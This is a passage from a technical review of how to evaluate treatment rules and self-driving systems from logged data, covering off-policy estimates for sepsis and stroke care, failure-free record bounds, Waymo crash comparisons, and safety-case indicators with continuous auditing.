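One way to test an evaluation method is to apply it to rules that are obviously bad. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used sepsis data to compare ten treatment rules, including learned rules, random treatment, no drugs and maximum doses. The comparison covered nine evaluation measures, three definitions of a good outcome and 13 groups of patients. The paper reports 17,550 evaluations, five times the number of combinations. The results depended heavily on the measure and on the definition of a good outcome, and in some cases random treatment scored higher than the learned rules.

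This means that at least some of these measures can't reliably distinguish random treatment from a learned rule, not that the two are equally good. A high score on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of safety. Published studies also use different measures, which makes their claims hard to compare.

Some researchers avoid formal estimates and plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient got and the dose the program recommended. If the curve is U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero, the recommendations look good. Gottesman and colleagues found the same curve when the recommendations were random and when they were always for no treatment. High doses go to the sickest patients, so patients with a large gap were often already likely to die.

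Another test checks the weights themselves. If the weights correct for recorded differences between patients, groups that received different treatments should look alike after weighting. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this test to sepsis records with up to 18 steps. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike only for the first two steps. When only fluids were considered, with five options instead of 25, it made them more alike for the first four.

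Spear and colleagues showed that the apparent balance produced by two common ways of limiting extreme weights, capping them and using the weighted form described earlier, was an artefact. With capping, for example, nearly every weight reaches the cap after enough steps, so all patients count equally and the comparison is the same as without weighting.

Spear and colleagues say their results could reflect confounding, a poor model of how doctors choose treatments, or a check that doesn't work over long periods. Their work shows that this check can't validate earlier sepsis results beyond the first few steps. It is a preprint and still has gaps, so it doesn't prove those results wrong. Even perfect balance on recorded characteristics wouldn't guarantee balance on unrecorded ones.

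### A gain that disappeared in stroke care

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined more patients with fewer decisions each, using data from 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. A learned rule chose among six drug strategies for preventing further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

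The effective sample size for importance sampling was only 0.21% of the log, or roughly 94 patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation. He tested 14 definitions of reward, including some that subtracted each patient's expected outcome, predicted using pre-treatment information. The table shows the estimated gain over doctors' decisions for six of these definitions. One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167.

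| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome, standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| Same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Three-month outcome minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Same, with early worsening minus prediction | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| One-year outcome minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

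The standard gain of +0.0069 is only about 4% of a point and would not have passed a correction for testing 14 rewards. The gain with the early-worsening penalty would have passed, but it also shrank to an amount that could be due to chance once Rhee removed the predicted outcome.

Rhee's explanation, that the reward partly measured how ill patients were to begin with, is plausible but incomplete. Both rules apply to the same patients, so subtracting a prediction made before treatment should change both averages equally and leave their difference the same. If the difference does change, the fitted model probably failed to separate prognosis from the effect of treatment. The model may have fit the data poorly, or it may have lacked information, since its state included only 421 features and the prediction used 743.

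Another complication in the three-month comparison is that the standard reward includes an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a good recovery, while the adjusted reward drops both. The one-year comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem, and there the gain disappeared entirely.

The adjusted results suggest that any average benefit from the learned rule is below about 4% of a point, too small to matter much to a patient, though they don't prove that there is no benefit. The study is a single-author preprint from one country. Nearly all the recorded features stayed the same between the two decisions, so the study provides little evidence about treatments with many steps.

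Rhee also found that the values a learning algorithm assigned to its own rule were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. If a developer reports the algorithm's own values, most of the reported value may therefore be overestimation.

### Staying close to what doctors already do

The simplest fix is to limit which decisions the new rule can make. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) builds rules from the treatments doctors choose most often in each state. Suppose doctors choose three treatments with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new rule drops the third and keeps the other two in the same proportion. Each decision then has a weight of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ten decisions have a combined weight of at most 2.9, compared with 3.4 million in the dosing example, and the effective sample size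 is about 35% of the log.

This makes the estimate much more reliable, provided the log contains all confounders. It also limits the rule to treatments doctors have tried. Gottesman and colleagues recommend accepting that limit, because past records can show which of the doctors' choices worked best but not how an untried treatment would have turned out.

### Lower bounds and repeated checks

A regulator may care less about the best estimate than about how bad the new rule could be. A high-confidence lower bound is a value that the true result will fall below only rarely, say 5% of the time. For independent patients and outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives one:

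lower bound = estimate − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Here b is the largest possible weight and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 patients and one decision each, the margin in the dosing example is 5.5 percentage points. The estimate is 84%, so the lower bound is 78.5%, still above the old rule's 77%. With ten decisions each, a margin of 5 points would require about 7 quadrillion patients under the same formula.

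Better formulas and capped weights both reduce the number of patients needed. If no outcome is negative, capping the weights can only lower the average estimate, so the lower bound remains valid. But when much of the new rule's benefit comes from heavily weighted patients, the capped bound may be too low to be useful. All of these bounds account only for errors due to chance, not for confounding.

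Continuous evaluation involves repeated checks, which raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose two versions are equally good and an operator runs an ordinary 5% significance test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches of patients. The chance that at least one test wrongly shows a difference is about 19%. An operator who stops at the first favourable result will therefore approve too many updates.

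Confidence sequences solve this problem by giving a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, however often someone checks and whenever they stop. A simple way to build one is to divide the 5% chance of error among the checks, allowing 5% / (k × (k + 1)) at check k. The first check gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the total never exceeds 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin at the 52nd weekly check is about 1.9 times as wide as it would be for a single planned check. More refined methods give narrower margins.

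### Allowing for hidden factors

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose we estimate from the log that a patient had a 20% chance of getting the high dose, but an unrecorded factor could have halved or doubled the odds. The true chance then lies between 11% and 33%, and the weight between 2.7 and 8.1 instead of 4.5. After ten such decisions, the highest possible weight is about 59,000 times the lowest. An analyst can report the worst result within this range, but over many steps the range will often be too wide to support any conclusion.

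The E-value is a common measure of how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio RR, it equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which would normally indicate a very robust result. But he points out that E-values address factors missing from the log, so they can't detect a problem with how the evaluation handles recorded factors.

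The E-value of 18.37 is also misleading. Rhee obtained the risk ratio behind it by dividing the gain by its standard error, a conversion he describes as non-standard. With this method, the E-value rises as the sample grows, even if the gain stays the same. The usual conversion divides by the standard deviation of outcomes across patients. If that were 0.3, which is a guess, the E-value would be about 1.2, so a weak hidden factor could explain the whole gain.

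### Asking experts or language models about untried treatments

Doctors can also estimate what would have happened under a treatment that a patient didn't get. Their time is expensive, so *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. It studied hospital patients who received potassium or sodium through a drip. A model used a summary of each patient's condition and some medical guidance to predict the blood level of potassium or sodium after a different dose. The researchers converted each prediction into a reward with a formula and added it to the data for predicting outcomes.

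To check the results, the researchers divided the patients into two groups and used one group's data to estimate the other's average reward, which they already knew. When one group had received low doses and the other high doses, the annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When they divided the patients by sex, the two groups had received similar treatment, and the annotations made little difference. The benefit levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium.

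These are good results for the situation where weighting fails, but the task was easy. Each case involved a single decision, doctors know well how the body responds to these treatments, and one blood test determined the reward. Also, the researchers could check the models' individual predictions only for doses that patients had received.

The reward is 1 within the normal range and falls slowly outside it. If the normal range for potassium ends at 5.0, a life-threatening level of 7.0 still scores 0.73. A small error in the average reward could therefore hide a serious error about dangerous doses.

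### Prospective trials

Where the log can't support the necessary assumptions, someone has to test the new rule on patients. Parbhoo and colleagues argue that stating the causal question precisely shows where such experiments are needed. A separate analysis by Rhee suggested that treatment effects were 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones. He proposes using this result as a reason to study severe cases in a trial, not as a reason to change their treatment.

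A randomized trial assigns each patient to the old or new version at random, so hidden factors can't systematically favour one version. It can also test decisions that the old version never made. The main difficulty is the number of patients needed, especially when an update changes few decisions. Suppose 21% of patients die under the old version, and the new version would treat 6% of patients differently, cutting the death rate in that group from 21% to 16%. The death rate across all patients would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. A conventional trial would need about 575,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

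The log can make the trial much smaller. If both versions run on every patient and the trial includes only patients on whom the versions disagree, about 1,900 patients are enough. At a disagreement rate of 6%, a hospital network would find that many among roughly 31,000 admissions. Each patient would enter the trial at the first disagreement, before either version's choice takes effect, and the assigned version would make the decisions from then on.

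## How much a record without failures proves

A trial can compare two versions only if enough patients die to show a difference. A self-driving fleet may go a long time without a death, and its operator will then want to use that record as evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record and on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p at each decision, and the decisions are independent. The chance of n decisions without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To get a bound with 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

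(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The audit of 3,000 unflagged decisions could therefore rule out only hazard rates above about 0.1%. After 30,000 braking decisions without a failure, which take only 50 minutes to collect at ten decisions a second, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. At the same pace, a monitor with that failure rate would still fail about every 17 minutes.

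The 95% means that a system with a worse failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the system is good enough, because that chance also depends on how many of the systems assessed are bad.

### From miles to deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

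That distance is the minimum because it assumes no one dies along the way. If one person dies, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, takes about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone.

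Fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate Waymo gave in an earlier update, over 4 million miles a week, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo's main comparison doesn't show whether the miles were free of deaths, because it combines deaths with serious injuries, regardless of fault. It also covers city streets without freeways, while the rate of 1.09 covers all US roads. Waymo updated its software while these miles were being driven, so how many of them count as evidence about the current version is a separate question.

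For lesser harms, the distance is ample. These approximate counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

With three serious crashes, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 35 million miles, compared with one per 4.7 million for human drivers. For some types of crash, the comparison is still uncertain. For example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which airbags deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, and Waymo doesn't mark that difference as statistically significant.

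### Starting from what the assessor can justify

Assessors usually know something about a system before it goes into service. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the record. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts they can defend, and calculates the lowest confidence that any prior with those parts would give.

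Suppose an assessor can justify 90% confidence that a monitor's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and nothing more. The operator wants to claim only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst-case prior, the whole 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a system with that rate is the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean record. The other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000. Such a system violates the claim, but by so little that it is the most likely of the bad ones to look clean. After n decisions without failure, the confidence is:

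0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

At the start, the odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean decision multiplies the odds by about 1.00009, so about 8,300 are enough. The rule of three required 30,000. The difference comes entirely from the prior, as other starting points show:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean decisions needed |
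|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |

The 90% therefore needs as much scrutiny as the log. Salako and Muhammad list independent test results, robustness analyses, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems as possible grounds for it. They recommend formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities, which nuclear risk assessors have used, but concede that these don't find a single objectively correct number. If several values are defensible, the assessor should report how the answer changes across them. The grounds must also come from outside the record, or the assessor counts the same evidence twice.

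90% may be reasonable for a simple protection system built to a strict standard, but it is much harder to defend for a neural network. Salako and Muhammad justify assuming that a classifier's failure rate is never zero by citing evaluations in which leading pedestrian detectors kept making errors. To claim a rate of 1 in 100,000, an assessor would need test results close to that rate from the monitor itself or from very similar ones.

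An operator may also care more about the next stretch of driving than about the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for that stretch. By their formula, after 8,300 decisions without a failure, the chance that the next 8,300 will also have none is at least about 90%, so the chance of a failure in the next 14 minutes could be about 10%. They stress that a result is conservative only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical model, so a cautious answer to one question may be too optimistic for another.

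### After the first failure

In their 2026 paper on driving software, Salako and Muhammad study what happens when the first failure occurs, and how much it matters if the log doesn't show whether it was a missed hazard or a false alarm.

The assessor in the example starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions. Before the first failure, assessors with and without information about failure types need exactly the same number of failure-free decisions, because there are no failures to classify.

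Suppose the monitor then fails for the first time after about 900 billion decisions. The record before the failure supported a bound only slightly weaker than the original target, and the assessor wants to regain 95% confidence in that bound.

| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| One failure of unknown type | About 9 billion |
| The type, and a minimum rate for each type | About 10 trillion |
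| The type, but only a minimum for the two rates combined | No number is enough |

A thousand cars driving nonstop, each making ten decisions a second, would make 9 billion decisions in 11 days and 10 trillion in about 32 years.

When the type is unknown, the worst-case good monitor fails 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions and the worst-case bad one about 1.10 times. A single failure hardly helps distinguish them, so confidence barely drops.

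Now suppose the log shows that the monitor missed a hazard. A good monitor's errors might be almost all false alarms, with a missed hazard only once in a million billion decisions, the lowest rate that Salako and Muhammad assume. A bad monitor might miss a hazard once in about 10 billion decisions. The miss therefore raises the odds that the monitor is bad by a factor of about 100,000, and it takes trillions of decisions without a failure to bring them back down.

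In the last row of the table, the assessor has no minimum for each type, so a good monitor might never miss a hazard. One miss rules out that kind of monitor, however good the later record is.

An assessor who doesn't know the failure types can therefore expect confidence to recover soon when it will take a thousand times as long or can't recover at all. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest. With two unclassified failures, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. If the lowest result is zero, the operator needs better records or better prior evidence, because more driving won't help.

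The factor of a thousand would be larger for a longer initial record. It also depends on the assumed minimum rates, though less than one might expect. If the minimum for each type were ten thousand times higher, at 1 in 100 billion, the formula would still require nearly 3 trillion further decisions.

In this example, stating so little beforehand also leads to a much weaker bound. By the rule of three, 900 billion decisions without a failure would bound the failure rate at about 3 in a trillion. The conservative method can't support a bound below the original target, which is about 30 times that rate, because the assessor made no claim about lower rates.

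### When clean operation lowers confidence

The calculations so far have treated decisions as independent, but decisions a tenth of a second apart are not. A monitor that misses a pedestrian now will probably miss the same pedestrian at the next decision. Suppose 50 minutes of driving contain 60 separate encounters, and all decisions within an encounter succeed or fail together. Then n is 60 instead of 30,000, and the rule of three gives a bound of 5% per encounter.

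Separate encounters may also share a reason for going well, such as dry weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how a little doubt about independence affects confidence. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, every outcome repeats the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length.

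In the earlier example, the assessor could keep the 90% prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 but allow a 1% chance that outcomes cluster. In the worst case, that 1% is the probability of a system that narrowly violates the claim and repeats its first outcome forever.

| Decisions without failure | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
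| 44,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% |

Confidence peaks at around 44,000 decisions and then falls towards zero. A system that fails once in 100,000 decisions has a 0.7% chance of making 500,000 without a failure, so the other explanation fits better as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad find the same rise and fall when they distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. The fall begins later when the assessor has less doubt about independence.

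This looks paradoxical, partly because of the choice of worst-case prior. A system that fails once in a billion decisions would easily produce such a record, but the assessor has given no separate reason to believe the system is that reliable. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that confidence doesn't collapse if the software might have no faults. If the assessor could justify 90% confidence that it has none, confidence in the example would level off at 98.9%. They consider this possible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for driving software that relies on machine learning.

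Evaluators should look for explanations of a clean record other than safe driving. The roads may have been easy, or the scorer may be missing failures. Staged hazards and random audits can reveal missed failures, but more driving with the same scorer can't.

A few failures can help build confidence in the system. They show that failures occur and that someone notices them, which rules out the extreme case. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then approach certainty, although this takes far more driving. This doesn't work with a weak prior. If the assessor was initially at least as confident that outcomes cluster as that the system meets its target, a few isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence permanently at zero.

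### Near-misses and minor crashes as substitutes

Counting near-misses, such as hard braking or narrow gaps, gives results much sooner than waiting for accidents. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate of any kind of event to within 20% takes 96 events. A fleet with 100 near-misses per million miles would collect that many in less than a million miles, compared with 8.8 billion miles for deaths.

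The near-miss rate then has to predict harm:

accidents per mile = near-misses per mile × share of near-misses that become accidents

Estimating crash rates from near-misses works only if the share of near-misses that end in a crash stays the same from one fleet or software version to the next. Suppose that share is 1 in 1,000. An update halves the number of near-misses but makes the car brake later in the remaining ones, so 1 in 400 now ends in a crash. Crashes rise by 25%, but someone counting only near-misses would think the car had become much safer. Measuring the new share to within 20% would take about 96 crashes, which defeats the purpose of counting near-misses.

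Waymo's figures allow a partial test, with minor crashes in place of near-misses. Among human drivers, about 5.7% of injury crashes cause a serious injury or death. The share is between about 3% and 6% in each of the five areas where Waymo operates, so it seems fairly stable. At the 5.7% rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about 10 serious ones. There were 3, and the probability of 3 or fewer by chance alone is below 1%.

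Data on airbag deployments would not have revealed this. For every 100 injury crashes, airbags deployed in about 43 crashes among human drivers and 44 among Waymo's cars, so the ratio of airbag crashes to injury crashes, unlike the other relationship, was nearly the same for people and software.

A likely reason is that nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, and such collisions in city traffic tend to be less severe. Here, the common event understated the improvement, which is a safer error than overstating it. But an update that prevented ten rear-end bumps and caused one extra head-on collision would reduce the number of crashes and might still increase the harm.

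The comparison has weaknesses. It relies on Waymo's own analysis, although the crash reports are public. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists cases without a report as unknown, so the count of 3 could rise. The injury figure for human drivers includes an estimate of unreported crashes, but the figure for serious injuries does not.

A short record can still provide useful early evidence about common harms. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles after 7.1 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. That 85% reduction was based on only about three crashes, but after 38 times the distance, the reduction is 82%. The first 7.1 million miles could have shown very little about serious injuries, because human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury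 crashes over that distance at today's benchmark rate.

Near-misses are further removed from harm than minor crashes, and Waymo's figures don't test whether near-misses predict crashes. Training the system on the score can also weaken the link between the two. A rise in near-misses is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weak evidence of fewer deaths until someone has checked how near-misses relate to deaths for that system.

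### Checking the same threshold repeatedly

The rule of three assumes that someone fixes the length of the record in advance and checks it once, whereas continuous evaluation checks it repeatedly. Suppose an operator approves a monitor as soon as it has made 30,000 decisions in a row without a failure, and restarts the count after every failure. A monitor that fails once in 10,000 decisions has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but an 81% chance of passing at some point in 300,000 decisions, or about eight hours of driving.

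Engineers normally restart the count after repairing a fault. This is reasonable if the repair works, but otherwise each restart just gives the system another chance to pass by luck.

Looking at many groups at once has the same effect. If an operator sorts decisions into 200 operating conditions and the monitor fails on average once in 10,000 decisions in each, about 10 conditions will have a clean record after 30,000 decisions each, purely by chance. An operator who approves the car for those conditions is approving it where the monitor is no more reliable than elsewhere.

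With the simple confidence sequence described earlier, the first attempt requires about 37,000 decisions without a failure, and the tenth about 77,000. A Bayesian assessor doesn't need this correction if the prior is sound, but has to count the whole record, including the failures before each restart.

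## How scores update a safety case

When a logged failure rate crosses the threshold set for it in a safety case, the claim it supports no longer holds, and anything that depends on that claim needs to be reviewed.

### From a number to a claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is the data that supports it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The table shows these parts for one claim about a self-driving car, with invented figures.

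| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car yields to pedestrians at crossings, failing at most once in 10,000 encounters |
| Argument | A car that detects pedestrians early enough, expects them to cross and brakes in time will yield |
| Evidence | Track tests with dummies, simulated crossings, and 30,000 logged encounters without a failure |
| Assumptions | The car detects pedestrians at 30 metres, including at night and in rain, and the scorer notices failures to yield |
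| Indicator | Confirmed failures to yield per 10,000 encounters, with a threshold of 1 |

The last row is a safety performance indicator, a term from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that the standard ties each indicator to a particular claim, so crossing its threshold counts as a violation of that claim.

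This is the main difference from an ordinary performance measure, such as average journey time or a planner's average PDMS. If the car fails to yield twice in every 10,000 encounters, a statement in the safety case has become false. Engineers will want to know why a fleet's average PDMS has fallen from 0.92 to 0.90, but that drop doesn't contradict anything in the safety case.

UL 4600 also separates lagging indicators, which count accidents, system failures and similar outcomes, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. In the example, confirmed failures to yield are a lagging indicator. A leading indicator would be the share of encounters in which the car first detects the pedestrian from less than 30 metres away.

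### Following a breach

Suppose the fleet has 100,000 encounters at crossings in a month, and reviewers confirm 18 failures to yield among the cases the scorer flagged. The threshold is 10. A fleet whose true failure rate was exactly at the threshold would have 18 or more failures in only about 1.4% of months, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Eleven failures would also exceed the threshold, but the same fleet would have at least that many in about 42% of months. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which counts will lead it to investigate and which will lead it to withdraw the claim.

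The tags in the log help locate the problem. If 14 of the 18 failures happened on rainy nights, which account for only 5,000 of the encounters, the failure rate on rainy nights is 28 in 10,000, compared with about 0.4 in 10,000 in all other conditions. The recordings might then show that on rainy nights the car often first detected pedestrians at 22 metres instead of 30.

The assumption about detection distance is now false for rainy nights, and so is the claim that the car yields in all approved conditions. Claims about the brakes are unaffected. Engineers could narrow the claim about yielding to exclude rainy nights, but they should be careful with the numbers supporting it because they chose the exclusion after seeing the failures.

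Software can mark the claim as violated within seconds, but somebody has to decide what happens to the fleet. *R-BED* gives this decision to a named authority, who can let the system continue, restrict it, stop it, order a repair or refer the decision upwards. Its rule for restrictions was written with AI agents in mind but is useful here. Running fewer cars limits the scale of the harm without removing its cause. Halving the fleet would leave about 9 failures a month, while taking every car off the road on rainy nights would leave 4 and remove the known cause. For severe or irreversible harms, *R-BED* also requires a control outside the AI model to enforce the restriction. A dispatch system that recalls the cars when it rains after dark would qualify if tests showed that it worked.

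A leading indicator could have prompted this decision sooner. In this example, rainy nights average 170 encounters a day and one failure to yield about every two days. If late detections rose from 1% to 10% of these encounters, they would go from about 2 a day to 17, and an analyst would notice almost at once. As with near-misses, the warning is useful only if late detection leads to failures to yield.

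The indicator itself can also fail. If an update to the scorer makes it miss half of the failures to yield, the count falls and the claim looks stronger. Herd and Heinemann describe a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues to add "meta-SPIs", monitors that check whether the indicators still work. For the crossing claim, a meta-SPI could track the share of staged failures that the scorer catches each week.

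### Updating confidence with subjective logic

In a safety case without numbers, a breach can refute a claim, but months of good performance leave it formally unchanged. Herd and Heinemann, whose method comes from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, want both to count. They use subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against:

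belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three always add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate.

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then added more uncertainty by hand, because a large test set can still be of poor quality.

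While the car drives in a simulator, a monitor checks every camera frame. A frame violates the indicator if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor computes an opinion about the indicator. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Nine good frames and one bad one give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and the same uncertainty.

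The method then updates the claim by adding the new observations to the old ones, as an ordinary statistical update would. If there were violations, it also moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence against the indicator.

The second step has a large effect. If we assume that the share of belief it moves equals the indicator's disbelief, and ignore the uncertainty added by hand, one bad frame in ten lowers belief in the claim from 0.956 to 0.876, whereas simply adding the observations would have left it at 0.956. Returning to 0.956 takes about 4,400 good frames in a row.

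Herd and Heinemann intend this asymmetry, putting a prompt reaction to violations ahead of an exact statistical update. In their simulation, the network missed several cones, probably because some hid others, and belief dropped and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a drive without violations, and a short night drive left considerable uncertainty.

However, the result can't be read as the probability that the claim is true. Under the same assumption, a network with one bad frame in every 10,000 would keep incurring penalties at the same rate, while each good frame would add less as the record grew. After 1.2 million frames, belief in the claim would be down to about 10%, although 99.99% of frames had passed. Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting old evidence so that it doesn't dominate, which would also limit this decline. Without a correction of this kind, the number works better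 as an alarm than as a measure of safety.

The indicator itself is a more basic problem. The claim rests on a detection rate of about 96%, but a network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would pass every check, and belief in the claim would rise. Frames without cones also count as good, so an hour on a road without cones would raise belief in the claim too. A better monitor would skip those frames and use a detection threshold closer to 96%.

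The method also treats each group of ten frames as independent, although consecutive groups often show the same cones. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption. The simulator gave their monitor the position of every cone. On a real road, a scorer or a human reviewer would have to work out these positions, and their mistakes would affect the opinion.

### Estimates for each situation

The breach at the crossings was found because the log separated rainy nights from other conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) builds this separation into its method by dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeping a separate opinion for each. It then combines these opinions into one overall figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

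They tested the method on a neural network that detects objects in recorded street images. The table shows its results for people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

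The network's overall detection rate of 0.653 looks very certain, but it doesn't show that the rate is only 0.25 in fog at dawn or dusk. These rates are useful for comparing situations, but a car with this network wouldn't necessarily miss a third of pedestrians, because the count treats each person in each image separately and a car gets many images of the same person.

Herd and colleagues list the fog result among those that need more testing because the uncertainty is high. But if the 22 observations are independent, the true detection rate is probably between 8% and 45%, and even 45% is far below the 65% for clear days. Although more testing would make the estimate more precise, an operator already has good reason to keep a car with this network off foggy roads.

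Weighting the situations by their frequency gives the same overall estimate as pooling all the images, 0.653, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with few observations and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. It is still only 0.0017, too small to alert someone who saw just the overall figure that fog was a problem, so the separate estimates matter much more than the corrected total.

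They also depend on knowing which situation the car was in. When this is unclear, the method splits the observation by probability. If there is an 80% chance that the car was in rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

Wrong labels are more dangerous than uncertain ones. Herd and colleagues moved part of the clear-day data into other situations and found that the estimates there became too optimistic, especially where data were scarce. The fog figures suggest that mislabelling can create false confidence, although Herd and colleagues conclude that it does not and that it mostly erodes the benefit of separate estimates. If a faulty weather label put 1% of the clear-day observations into the fog group, the estimated detection rate there would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

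Estimates for small groups are also sensitive to the assessor's starting assumption. For fog, moving from a pessimistic to an optimistic assumption raises the estimate from 0.22 to 0.28, while on clear days the same change makes almost no difference. The network had only one chance to detect a truck on a foggy night and failed, but the method estimates the detection rate there at 0.33 instead of zero. That estimate is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it is not evidence that the network detects a third of such trucks.

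### Certificates tied to running evidence

A certification body could use the same flow of evidence to decide whether a certificate is still valid. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* points out that conventional audits typically happen every six to twelve months. A car maker that updates its software monthly would release six to twelve versions between audits.

The most detailed proposal is *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, says in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* that it played a key role in writing the specification.

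The provider of the AI system first translates each requirement into a measurement with a threshold and a schedule. Regulators, customers or other interested parties review this plan at the start and again after significant changes. The assessment then runs in cycles, in which software collects logs, test results and other data, compares them with the thresholds and reports whether the system conforms. The next cycle checks whether any corrections worked.

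A new cycle can start at a planned point, such as a scheduled review or the release of a new model, or in response to an event, such as a shift in the incoming data, a drop in performance or a security anomaly.

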